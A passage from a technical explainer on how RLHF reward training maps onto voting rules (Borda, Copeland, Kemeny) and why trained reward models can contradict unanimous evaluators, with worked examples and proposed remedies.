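| Pooled | 69–41 | 85–25 | B |

A beats C more often than B does in both countries, but B beats C more often in the pooled data. This happens because most of A's comparisons with C come from the country where C is popular, while most of B's come from the country where it isn't. A developer would probably not notice, because the pooled data contain as many comparisons of A with C as of B with C.

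### Near-duplicate responses

Reward models inherit Borda's sensitivity to clones, so several rewordings of one answer can skew even a uniform sample of pairs.

In the earlier profile of 25 evaluators, C leads B on Borda score, 27 to 26. Suppose a paraphrase of B is added, and evaluators split evenly between B and the paraphrase but otherwise treat the two alike. B gains 12.5 points from its comparison with the paraphrase, while C gains only 11, because 11 evaluators prefer C to B. B then leads, 38.5 to 38. In general, adding such a copy of a response raises the original's Borda score relative to any response it beats by majority, and lowers it relative to any response that beats it by majority.

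Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang propose a remedy, described by Halpern and colleagues, in which a near-duplicate should get almost the same reward as the original and leave all other rewards almost unchanged. They represent each response $y$ as a point and give it a weight $w(y)$, the probability that a randomly chosen point lies closer to $y$ than to any other response in the sample. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

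If the three original answers each represent a third of the space, B and its paraphrase each get a weight of 1/6. If comparing a response with itself or its paraphrase counts as a tie, the weighted Borda scores are 0.527 for C, 0.513 for B and 0.460 for A, which restores the original order.

Procaccia and his coauthors prove that the method works as long as evaluators' preferences change only gradually from one response to the next. Whether they do depends on how the developer measures distance between responses. "Take this with food" and "Never take this with food" share most of their words but give opposite advice. If the measure places them close together, the method will treat them as duplicates even though evaluators see a large difference. The weights also depend on which region of possible responses the developer chooses to sample from.

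### Majority-voted labels

Some developers take a majority vote on each comparison before training, which replaces every share above one half with 1 and every share below one half with 0. The left side of step 2 is then the number of rivals a response beats, so the rewards follow Copeland's rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025) and call the method *Copeland RLHF*. If evaluators submit complete rankings, the method satisfies unanimity and both majority conditions.

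For the five evaluators, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the rewards now rank A first, B second and C third. Because A never loses, the rewards are finite only if training includes a penalty. For the 25 evaluators, all three responses get the same reward, which matches the three-way tie under Copeland's rule.

The theorem assumes that the majority is a majority of the whole population, but in practice a few annotators vote on each comparison. Suppose a large pool has the same preferences as the five evaluators, and the developer collects many comparisons of each pair, drawing a new panel from the pool for each comparison.

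| Annotators per comparison | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the panel prefers A to B | 60% | 65% | 68% |
| A's expected wins against B and C | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.37 |
| B's expected wins against A and C | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.32 |

With three annotators per comparison, B still gets the highest reward, and A overtakes it only with five. Small panels therefore produce a rule between Borda and Copeland, and panel size can change the winner.

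### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues also use the Copeland result to defend standard training. They argue that RLHF works so well in practice, despite violating so many axioms, because real datasets have a special structure. They assume that exactly one labeler compares each pair of responses to a prompt. Different labelers may handle different pairs, and the labels may form cycles.

Every observed share is then 0 or 1, so ordinary training already follows Copeland's rule. A response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest reward, so Condorcet consistency holds. If the labels form a ranking, the rewards reproduce it, so pairwise majority consistency holds too.

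The evidence for the assumption is mostly indirect. Xiao and colleagues argue that a second label on every comparison would double the cost of annotation. They also cite OpenAI's procedure for InstructGPT, in which a labeler ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. They don't survey datasets, and some datasets don't fit the assumption. MultiPref, for example, has four annotators per comparison.

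A more serious problem is that the "majority" in this theorem is just the one person who labels each pair. Suppose a separate random draw decides which of the five people labels each pair. Then B wins both its comparisons 40% of the time, A wins both of its own 36% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24%. The reward model faithfully reproduces the labels, but they are more likely to favor B than A, even though a majority of the five prefers A to each rival. If one person labels all three pairs, as in OpenAI's procedure, A wins 60% of the time, and training amounts to random dictatorship for that prompt.

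A reward model also learns from thousands of prompts at once. If A, B and C are styles of answer that recur across prompts, and the model gives each style a single reward, it effectively pools the labels from those prompts, so the shares are fractions again. B then wins, as in the table's case of one annotator per comparison. The theorem therefore shows that training follows the labels when they are consistent, but not that it follows what most people want.

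As Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, unanimity fails under the assumption, but for a rather artificial reason. With one label per pair, every comparison counts as unanimous, so the axiom would require the model to agree with every label. No ranking can do this if the labels form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, but they concede that the majority properties are "largely incidental", a by-product of limited budgets, and recommend a majority vote when developers collect several labels per comparison.

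### Loss functions for other voting rules

A developer can also change the loss instead of the labels. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) compares three losses and matches each to a voting rule. In the table, $d = r(a) - r(b)$ is the model's margin on a label that records a preference for $a$ over $b$, and $\tau$, $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ are positive numbers the developer chooses.

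| Loss | Cost of the label | Intended rule |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | $\log(1 + e^{-d/\tau})$ | Borda |
| Soft Copeland | $-\tanh\big[\kappa\big(\sigma(d/\tau) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2} d^2$ | Copeland |
| Soft Kemeny | $\sigma(-d/\tau)$ | Kemeny |

As $\tau$ shrinks, the Soft Kemeny loss on each label approaches 0 if the model agrees with the label and 1 if the model contradicts it, however large the margin. The total loss therefore approaches the number of contradicted labels, which Kemeny's rule minimizes. An and colleagues prove that the rewards minimizing this loss approach a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking the model can represent if it can't represent a Kemeny ranking. For the five evaluators, this loss therefore puts A first.

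Finding that minimum may be hard. Unlike the logistic loss, the Soft Kemeny loss is nearly flat where a prediction is badly wrong, so training may leave a large mistake uncorrected. An and colleagues make claims about the minimum but don't address whether training reaches it.

The case for the Soft Copeland loss is weaker. Its main theorem shows that a quantity derived from the loss approaches a count of wins under the learned rewards, but it doesn't connect those wins to the evaluators' majorities. When $\kappa$ is very large and the penalty $\lambda$ is negligible, the loss adds the same amount for every label the rewards contradict, which is Kemeny's objective again. When $\lambda$ is very large, the margins stay small, the loss is nearly linear in them, and the rewards follow Borda. For the 25 evaluators, the ranking therefore moves between Borda's C, B, A and Kemeny's B, C, A depending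 on these settings, whereas Copeland would tie all three. A developer who wants Copeland's rule should take the majority vote on each pair before training.

*Hinge loss*, which is $\max(0, 1 - d)$ per label, only roughly matches Borda, although An and colleagues also class it as "Borda-like". For the five evaluators, hinge loss gives A and B the same reward, one point above C, while Borda puts B ahead.

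The experiments compared three losses on simulated preferences over five, seven or nine options, with a free reward for each option. Training with the Soft Copeland loss recovered the Copeland winner when there was a stable majority. A loss that targets Kemeny's rule would do the same, since both rules select a Condorcet winner. The Soft Kemeny loss produced rankings much closer to the Kemeny ranking than the logistic loss did. Surprisingly, the reported rankings from the logistic loss were far from the Kemeny ranking even when the simulated preferences followed a single scale of utility. If options with higher utility do better against every rival, Borda and Kemeny give the same ranking, so that gap probably comes from how the models were trained and not from the voting rule.

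## Why can a trained reward model contradict unanimous evaluators?

If a reward model can give each response any reward, and the data contain every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda score and so never reverses a preference that all the evaluators share. Real reward models can't set each reward independently, because they compute every reward from the same parameters, so raising one response's reward changes others too. This constraint alone can make a trained model contradict a preference that all the evaluators share, even if each of them ranks every response without error.

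### Rewards computed from features

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the problem in a model they call *linear social choice*. Each option $c$ is a list of $d$ numbers, its feature vector $x_c$. A reward function is a list of $d$ weights, $\theta$, and the reward of an option is the weighted sum of its features:

$$r_\theta(c) = \langle \theta, x_c \rangle = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}.$$

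Each evaluator ranks the options using their own weight vector. The developer sees only the rankings and must use them to choose a single weight vector. This setup resembles a common reward model design, in which a language model turns a prompt and response into a feature vector and a final layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the features. If the developer keeps the language model fixed and trains only the final layer, the reward is linear in those features.

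Some rankings are then unattainable. With a single feature, only one ranking and its reverse are attainable. With two features, six options form 15 pairs, and each pair changes order only when the weight vector crosses a particular line through the origin. These lines cut the plane into at most 30 sectors, so at most 30 of the 720 possible rankings are attainable. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows that every ranking is attainable if there are at most $d+1$ options and their features have no accidental alignments, such as three options on one line.

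Even with the restriction, this model always has weights that agree with the evaluators whenever they are unanimous. Any evaluator's own weight vector ranks every unanimous pair correctly, since that evaluator is one of the people who agree. So does a weighted sum of the evaluators' vectors, as long as no evaluator has a negative weight. But training can still produce weights that contradict unanimous evaluators.

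### The theorem

For every evaluator who prefers $a$ to $b$, training adds a loss $\ell(r(b) - r(a))$, which for most loss functions grows as the model puts $b$ further ahead. A loss is *convex* if its slope never falls as this gap grows, and *strictly convex* if the slope always rises. Ge and colleagues prove the following (their Theorem 3.1). **Suppose the loss is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex, and some gap costs less than a tie. Then choosing linear rewards by minimizing the loss violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency for some options and evaluators.**

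The theorem covers the logistic loss of the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential loss and the hinge loss. The condition about ties excludes losses that are lowest when all rewards are equal, because setting every weight to zero would minimize those losses. Pairwise majority consistency applies here only if some weight vector can produce the majority ranking.

In the previous section, unanimity failed because some pairs had more labels than others. Here it fails even though every evaluator ranks every option and all pairs count equally.

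### Fourteen contested pairs and one unanimous pair

The proof starts with three options that two groups rank in opposite orders, then adds a near-copy of each. The table gives a numerical version with five evaluators, three with weights (1, 3) and two with weights (−1, 0). The last column shows the rewards under the fitted weights, about (0.22, 0.09), which minimize the Bradley–Terry loss.

| Option | Features | Score for the three | Score for the two | Fitted reward |
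|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| A′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| B | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| B′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The two groups disagree about 14 of the 15 pairs and agree only that C′ is better than C. The fitted rewards match the 3–2 majority on all 14 contested pairs but rank C above C′, even though all five evaluators prefer C′. They also violate pairwise majority consistency, because three of the five evaluators submit the same attainable ranking and the fitted rewards produce a different one.

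Without the copies, two features are enough to give A, B and C any rewards relative to one another, and the best rewards are about 0.54, 0.27 and 0. The weights (0.27, 0) produce exactly these values, so the second feature gets no weight. If each copy is placed exactly on top of its original, every comparison between two different originals appears four times, and comparing an option with its own copy adds a constant to the loss, so the best weights stay the same. Moving the copies a short distance then changes the best weights only slightly, so the first feature still dominates. C′ has less of the first feature than C, so it gets a lower reward, although every evaluator thinks its advantage on the second feature makes up for that.

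Nasipuri and colleagues report that the published proof uses an incorrect weight vector and that correcting it establishes the theorem. Ge and colleagues give the larger group the weights (1, 1). But C′ has two fewer units of the first feature for each extra unit of the second, so an evaluator with those weights would prefer C, and the groups wouldn't agree about anything. The larger group has to value the second feature more than twice as much as the first, as with the weights (1, 3). This correction doesn't affect the rest of the argument, because the loss depends only on the rankings, not the weights behind them.

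The example also needs more than the first three options. Hollender and Kraiczy note that three options in a plane can have any reward differences if they don't lie on a line, so Bradley–Terry training on complete data respects unanimity whenever finite weights minimize the loss. They show that adding a close enough copy of one of the three as a fourth option makes the trained model violate unanimity.

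### A limited budget of weight

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with an even smaller example, in which a model trained only on one evaluator's consistent labels contradicts that evaluator. The evaluator has weights $(\varepsilon, 1)$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, and the options are $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 0)$ and $c = (-\delta, \delta)$, with $\delta$ small. The developer must choose a weight vector of length 1.

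Take $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$. The evaluator scores $a$ at 0.5, $c$ at 0.05 and $b$ at 0, and so ranks them $a$, $c$, $b$. The weights that minimize the Bradley–Terry loss are about (0.998, 0.055). They give $c$ a reward of about −0.09, which puts it below $b$. The evaluator's own weights, scaled to length 1, would rank all three pairs correctly but have a higher total loss:

| Comparison | Loss with the evaluator's weights (0.447, 0.894) | Loss with the best weights (0.998, 0.055) |
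|---|---|---|
| $a$ over $b$ | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| $a$ over $c$ | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| $c$ over $b$ | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Option $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ mainly in the first feature and is about 1 away from each, so shifting weight to that feature widens both reward gaps. Options $b$ and $c$ are only 0.14 apart, so a weight vector of length 1 can separate their rewards by at most 0.14, and ranking them correctly can lower the loss only a little. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on length to a budget. Comparisons in common directions and comparisons between options that are far apart have more influence on how that budget is divided among the features.

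Without the limit, the problem disappears for a single evaluator. Multiplying the weights (0.5, 1) by 100 gives rewards of 50 for $a$, 5 for $c$ and 0 for $b$, and the total loss falls below 0.01. Larger multiples bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. If the rewards rank any pair wrongly, that pair alone adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the loss.

When evaluators disagree, large weights can increase the loss. A contested pair contributes $\log(1+e^{-t})$ for each evaluator on one side and $\log(1+e^{t})$ for each on the other, where $t$ is the gap between the two rewards. One of these terms grows as the gap widens, whichever option has the higher reward. For a pair that divides five evaluators 3–2, the average loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the majority's choice leads by 0.41. It rises to 0.93 for a lead of 2 and 2.01 for a lead of 5. Contested pairs therefore limit the weights in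 the directions of their feature differences. If those directions span the feature space, they limit the entire weight vector, even though the developer never set a limit.

In the example with six options, the fitted weight vector has length 0.24. C and C′ are 0.11 apart, so even if the whole vector pointed from C toward C′, their rewards would differ by less than 0.03. Fitting the five unanimous votes for C′ can therefore barely reduce the loss. The contested pairs have a larger effect, since 12 of the 14 are at least 0.9 apart, and putting weight on the first feature usually fits the votes on those pairs better.

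Disagreement about other options can therefore lead the reward model to contradict a preference that all the evaluators share. A developer who looked only at the label counts would see a 5–0 result and expect it to be the prediction in the dataset least likely to be wrong.

### Rules that use only majorities

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training removes the terms that penalize large gaps in the majority's favor. Ge and colleagues show that this restores pairwise majority consistency for any nondecreasing loss under which some gap costs less than a tie. But it doesn't restore unanimity. They prove that **no rule with linear output can satisfy unanimity if it uses only the direction of each pairwise majority.**

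Their example has four features and nine options. P1 has one unit of the first feature and nothing else, P2 one unit of the second, and so on to P4. N1 to N4 follow the same pattern with minus one unit. The ninth option, M, has a fifth of a unit of every feature.

No weight vector ranks M first. M's reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four-fifths of the absolute value of the weight with the largest magnitude. If that weight is positive, the P option with that feature scores higher than M. If it is negative, the corresponding N option does.

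Five evaluators each rank one of the P options first and M second. The table shows four possible profiles with different rankings, which Ge and colleagues chose so that all four have the same majority on each of the 36 pairs. No more than two evaluators rank the same option first, so M beats every other option by majority in all four.

| Profile | First choices of the five evaluators | P option that nobody ranks first |
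|---|---|---|
| 1 | P2, P3, P3, P4, P4 | P1 |
| 2 | P1, P1, P3, P3, P4 | P2 |
| 3 | P1, P1, P2, P2, P4 | P3 |
| 4 | P1, P1, P2, P2, P3 | P4 |

A rule that uses only majorities must return the same ranking for all four profiles, and that ranking has to put some option above M. If that option is P1, the rule contradicts all five evaluators in profile 1, who prefer M to P1. Ranking P2, P3 or P4 above M contradicts all the evaluators in profiles 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and ranking an N option above M contradicts all of them in every profile.

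Copeland's rule never contradicts a unanimous preference when every ranking is attainable, even though it can't distinguish a 5–0 majority from a 3–2 majority either. In the linear model, the Copeland ranking may be unattainable. The rule then has to depart from it, and knowing only which side won each majority isn't enough to determine which departures would contradict a unanimous preference.

The size of each majority shows which pairs are unanimous, but a rule that uses this information can still override them. Ge and colleagues consider a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the attainable ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments. This rule ignores how far apart the rewards are, so it doesn't have to divide limited weight among the pairs, but it still violates unanimity. Among five evaluators, reversing a unanimous pair adds five contradictions, while following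 a 3–2 majority instead of opposing it removes one. If the features allow the rule to follow more than five such majorities only by reversing one unanimous pair, reversing it produces fewer contradictions overall. Any method that adds up disagreements risks overriding unanimous pairs in this way unless it protects them separately, as one of the remedies does.

### Polynomials and small networks

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward function doesn't guarantee unanimity if its flexibility has a fixed limit. Their first result covers polynomial reward functions, which can also square features or multiply them together. For any fixed degree $k$, training can violate both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. This result holds for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie, such as the logistic loss.

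A trained reward model can contradict unanimous evaluators with only two features and three voters. Suppose written principles act as the voters, the features are helpfulness and harmlessness, and helpfulness has two of the three votes. The two principles disagree about every pair of responses except one, in which the responses are nearly identical but one is slightly better on both features.

Because helpfulness has more votes, the best rewards favor the more helpful response in each contested pair. Hollender and Kraiczy arrange the responses so that the negative of the sum of the two features gives exactly these rewards when the near-copies coincide. This formula works because harmlessness falls faster than helpfulness rises from one response to the next. The arrangement also ensures that no other polynomial of degree $k$ or less fits equally well, except the same formula plus a constant.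 When the near-copies move slightly apart, the fitted polynomial stays close to this formula, so the response that is both more helpful and more harmless gets the lower reward.

The uniqueness comes from placing $k+1$ responses on each of $k$ parallel lines and one more off the lines. If two polynomials of degree $k$ match at $k+1$ points on a line, they match along the whole line. If they match on all $k$ lines and at the point off them, they are identical. Including the near-copy, this takes $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree 10.

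The second result concerns neural networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. For every number of units $w \ge 2$ (the network's width), there is a finite limit on the size of the network's parameters under which training can violate unanimity. The conditions on the loss are the same, and two features and three voters are again enough.

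A network of this kind divides the plane into at most $q = 1 + w + w(w-1)/2$ regions and is linear within each. The construction uses $w$ groups of $3q$ responses, so at least three responses in every group must share a region. Three responses that don't lie on a line determine a linear function. The contested responses can thus determine the network's slope near the unanimous pair, and Hollender and Kraiczy make that slope point the wrong way. They conjecture that similar results hold for deeper networks and for transformers of any fixed size, with suitable limits on the parameters.

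### What the worst cases show about large models

In these theorems, the reward model is fixed first, and the responses are then chosen to make it fail. A developer usually has some idea of the data before choosing a model and can pick a larger one. For any finite set of distinct responses, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign them any rewards. Bradley–Terry training on complete, evenly sampled comparisons of those responses would then rank them by Borda count and respect unanimity.

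The construction for networks needs $3wq + 3$ responses, which is 27 for width 2, 1,683 for width 10, and about 1.5 billion for width 1,000. Hollender and Kraiczy don't claim that these numbers are the smallest possible, so the failure may also occur with fewer responses. Still, the proof gives little reason to expect this particular failure in a wide network trained on a typical dataset.

A reward model with a linear final layer on fixed features is more at risk of contradicting unanimous evaluators. Even with 10,000 features, it can't set the difference in reward independently for each of the roughly 162,000 comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Most developers can adjust the features during training, which gives the model much more freedom, but the linear theorem doesn't cover that case.

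The failures involve near-copies, and in the example with six options, the rewards of the reversed pair differ by only 0.02. Giving C′ the same reward as C would have raised the total loss by less than 0.1%, so a training run that stopped slightly early might not have reversed them.

But small errors on similar responses can be a sign of large errors on responses that nobody has compared. An error in a linear reward extends to every pair that differs in the same direction, and it grows with the distance between the two responses. Suppose the system later produces a response with features (−10, 5), which is a hundred times as far from C as C′ is, in the same direction. All five evaluators would strongly prefer it to C, but its fitted reward is 1.76 lower. If the language model originally gave the two responses equal probability, further training with $\beta = 1$ would make C almost six times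 as probable as the new response. Comparing two responses that far apart would have corrected the weights, but the data contained only near-copies in that direction.

Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and present the axioms as a way to examine alignment methods. Micha (2025), one of the same researchers, goes further in a conference abstract, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Micha lists four axioms, claims that a widely used algorithm satisfies none of them, and suggests reconsidering which algorithms developers use when preferences are diverse. Theorem 3.1 supports the claim about the algorithm for unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, but it doesn't cover the other two axioms or how often violations occur.

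Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often they occur in one dataset. It comes from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for deliberation. The researchers sampled 500 questions at a time and used an existing language model to turn each question and statement into 768 features. They then fitted a linear Bradley–Terry reward to all the rankings together. It reversed 2.2% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs with a smaller majority. When they compressed the features, leaving the weights less freedom, unanimous reversals became more common:

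| Number of features | 150 | 200 | 250 | 500 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous pairs reversed | 8.3% | 6.7% | 6.3% | 3.3% | 2.2% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the rates may not carry over to deployed reward models. Nasipuri and colleagues kept the features fixed, limited each weight to between −1 and 1, and stopped the fitting after at most 100 steps. They also tested the reward on the rankings they had fitted it to, so the figures don't measure how it performs on new statements.

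This experiment also doesn't assume, as the theorem does, that each person's ranking comes from some weight vector, so it may have been impossible for any linear reward to satisfy all the unanimous preferences at once. But that can't explain most of the reversals at 768 features, because a linear reward the researchers fitted by a different method reversed only 0.4% of unanimous pairs.

Unanimity among five people is also weaker evidence of a shared preference than unanimity among fifty. If five people choose between two statements at random, they all agree one time in 16. The reported rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs in this dataset were unanimous, so some may have been unanimous by chance. A model that reverses such a pair, based on patterns in hundreds of other rankings, could better estimate what the wider public prefers. But it still overrules all five people who voted,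 which matters if the purpose is to respect their preferences.

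## How can unanimity be restored, and what does it cost?

A developer who wants a reward model to respect evaluators' unanimous preferences can change the rule for choosing the weights, the comparisons evaluators make, or the form of the reward. Researchers have tried all three for linear rewards on fixed features.

### Three evaluators and five options

We can compare the remedies using five options described by three features. Options A, B and C each have one unit of a single feature (the first, second and third, respectively) and none of the others. D has none of the three features, and M has a quarter of a unit of each.

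| Evaluator | Weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, −1, −2) | A, M, D, B, C |
| 2 | (−2, 4, −1) | B, M, D, C, A |
| 3 | (−1, −2, 4) | C, M, D, A, B |

The evaluators agree about only one pair, M and D, and all three prefer M. M also beats every other option by majority, but no weights can rank it first, because its features are the average of the other four options' features and so its reward is the average of their rewards.

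Bradley–Terry training on all ten pairs ranks D first with a reward of 0, ahead of M at about −0.20 and A, B and C at about −0.27 each. Two of the three evaluators prefer D to each of A, B and C, so training pushes all three weights below zero, and M's reward falls with them. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training still leaves D ahead of M.

### Leximax Copeland subject to unanimity

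Ge and colleagues replace the loss with a voting rule that fills the ranking from the top. The rule gives each place to the option with the highest Copeland score among those that can go there in an attainable ranking that keeps the places already filled and respects every unanimous preference. It needs only the majority winner of each pair and the list of unanimous pairs. It returns an attainable ranking and weights that produce it.

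In the example, M has a Copeland score of 4, D has 3, and A, B and C have 1 each.

1. M can't come first under any weights. D can, but everyone prefers M to D. A, B and C are tied, so suppose the alphabet decides and A takes first place.
2. M can come second and D third, so they do.
3. B and C are tied again, so B comes fourth and C last.

The result is A, M, D, B, C, which is evaluator 1's ranking. Without the requirement about unanimous pairs, D would have come first.

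To test whether an option can take a place, the rule looks for weights $\theta$ that satisfy

$$r_\theta(a) \ge r_\theta(b) + 1$$

for every pair $a, b$ whose order is already settled or would be settled by the placement. The 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying all the weights by a large number widens every gap. This is a *linear program*, a problem with linear constraints that computers can solve efficiently.

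Ge and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity, majority consistency and, whenever the majority ranking is attainable, pairwise majority consistency. It also satisfies *winner monotonicity*, meaning the winner stays first if an evaluator moves it up their ranking. The proof assumes that each evaluator's ranking comes from some weight vector. Any evaluator's own ranking is then attainable and puts every unanimous pair in the agreed order, so the rule can always return a ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that without this assumption, the rule may be unable to fill even first place.

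With only two features, the rule often returns a single evaluator's ranking. Suppose the number of evaluators is odd and they all agree on at least one pair of options. Their weight vectors then lie within a half-circle, so we can order the evaluators by angle. For any two options, the supporters of each are at opposite ends of this order, so every majority includes the evaluator in the middle. The rule therefore returns that evaluator's ranking, much as the median voter's preference wins in Black's theorem.

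The rule's main practical drawback is that it ranks the options but does not determine the sizes of the gaps between them, which further training depends on. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good properties does not necessarily produce a language model with the same properties.

The guarantee also covers only the options in the data. The weights (4, −0.1, −3.5) rank the five options in the same order as evaluator 1's weights. But they give a new response with features (1, 1, 1.2) a reward of −0.3, which puts it below D, although all three evaluators would prefer it to D.

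Running the rule can require solving a linear program for every option it tries in every place in the ranking, which could mean about two million programs for 2,000 options. The rule also requires reliable information about which pairs evaluators rank unanimously. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample of evaluators, or fitting a weight vector to each evaluator's labels and using it to predict the rest of their ranking. But even if twenty sampled evaluators agree, a twenty-first may not, and every pair wrongly marked as unanimous adds a constraint that the final ranking has to satisfy.

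Requiring unanimity can also make a rule violate other axioms. The linear version of Kemeny's rule satisfies *ranking separability*, a condition on merging two groups of evaluators, but violates unanimity. Ge and colleagues show that the rule no longer satisfies separability if it must respect every pairwise ranking on which all evaluators agree. Leximax Copeland also violates separability.

### Comparisons in every direction

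Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. Every comparison has a *difference vector*, $x_a - x_b$. With linear rewards, its direction determines which evaluators prefer $a$, while its length only scales the reward gap. They prove that training satisfies unanimity if the difference vectors cover all directions uniformly and have equal length, and every evaluator judges all of them. The result also requires a loss that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at a tie, and at least two evaluators whose weights point in different directions.

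For the Bradley–Terry loss, a short calculation shows why uniform directions help. Let $u$ be the reward gap in favor of the option that an evaluator prefers. The loss on that label splits into two parts:

$$\log(1+e^{-u}) = \log\big(e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}\big) - \frac{u}{2}.$$

The first part would be the same if the evaluator had preferred the other option. Over uniform comparisons of equal length, it adds up to an amount that depends only on the length of $\theta$. The second part adds up to a reward for pointing in the evaluator's direction. If $v_i$ is evaluator $i$'s weight vector, the total is

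$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = n\,h(\lVert\theta\rVert) - k\,\Big\langle \theta,\ \sum_{i=1}^n \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert} \Big\rangle, \qquad k > 0.$$

For a given length of $\theta$, the loss is lowest when $\theta$ points in the same direction as the sum. Training therefore averages the evaluators' directions and counts each evaluator equally. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, every term in the sum favors $a$, so the average does too. For other losses, Hollender and Kraiczy show that turning $\theta$ closer to an evaluator's direction always lowers that evaluator's share of the loss. If $\theta$ contradicted a unanimous preference, we could turn it closer to every evaluator's direction at once and lower the total loss, so it can't be the best fit.

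In the example with five options, the average direction is (1, 1, 1), so A, B and C tie for first, followed by M and then D. Unlike leximax Copeland, this remedy also preserves unanimity for responses that nobody has compared, because the weights match the evaluators' preferences in every direction where the evaluators are unanimous.

It doesn't guarantee pairwise majority consistency. In the previous section's example with six options, three evaluators had weights (1, 3) and two had weights (−1, 0). Their average direction is about (−0.35, 0.94), which ranks B above A, although three of the five prefer A. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is a flaw. If a share $p$ of evaluators has one weight vector and the rest have another, pairwise majority consistency would make the output jump from one vector to the other as $p$ passes one half. Many developers would prefer a gradual change.

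A developer can easily make the difference vectors equal in length by dividing each one by its length before computing the loss. In the example with six options, this step alone changes the fitted weights from (0.22, 0.09) to about (0.03, 0.92), which puts C′ above C and reproduces the majority ranking. It also puts M above D in the example with five options. Rescaling doesn't guarantee unanimity, however. If the developer collects twice as many labels on A–D, B–D and C–D as on the other pairs, D ranks above M again, even with rescaling. Uniform directions alone don't guarantee unanimity either. Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-feature case in which the directions are uniform but the difference vectors trace an ellipse instead of a circle, and training violates unanimity.

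Rescaling gives a comparison between two nearly identical answers as much influence as one between two very different answers. This protects a unanimous preference between near-copies, but evaluators' labels are probably least reliable on such pairs.

Uniform directions are much harder to achieve. A developer can look for overrepresented directions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and give the others more weight. But reweighting can't add missing directions. For each one, the developer would have to find two responses whose features differ in exactly that direction, and a language model may never produce them. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would bring a finite dataset close enough to uniform.

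### Correcting individual rewards

Nasipuri and colleagues accept the data as they are and relax the reward instead. They give each option $a$ its own correction $\varepsilon_a$, so that its reward is $\langle\theta, x_a\rangle + \varepsilon_a$, and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon} \sum_a |\varepsilon_a| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle\theta, x_a - x_b\rangle + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta \ \text{ for } (a,b)\in\mathcal{P}, \qquad -1\le\theta_j\le 1.$$

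Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the list of pairs that must be in the right order, and $\eta$ is the smallest gap allowed between the two rewards in a pair. The limits on the weights fix the scale, so corrections can be compared with it.

If the majority preferences form no cycle, $\mathcal{P}$ contains all of them. If they do form a cycle, the method sorts the options by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drops every majority preference for a later option over an earlier one. This never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers $a$ to $b$, then every option that beats $a$ also beats $b$, and so does $a$ itself, so $b$ comes later. No option beats a Condorcet winner, so it comes first and keeps all its victories. The corrected reward therefore satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, whatever the features are and whether or not the evaluators'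 preferences are linear.

In the example with five options, M has no losses, D has one, and A, B and C have three each. Sorting the options by losses and breaking ties alphabetically overrides only the majority for C over A. The best weights are $(-\eta, -2\eta, -3\eta)$, and the only correction is $2.5\eta$ for M, which moves it into first place. The corrected ranking is M, D, A, B, C, which no linear reward could produce.

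How large can the total correction get? For $m$ options it is at most

$$\eta\left\lfloor \frac{m^2}{4}\right\rfloor,$$

because a developer could set every weight to zero and use corrections alone to space the options $\eta$ apart around zero. For five options the bound is $6\eta$. Nasipuri and colleagues also construct cases that need at least half the bound. They note that the total stays below a constant if $\eta$ is at most about $1/m^2$, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because $\eta$ only sets the unit of measurement. Halving it at least halves the total correction without making the features any better at representing the preferences.

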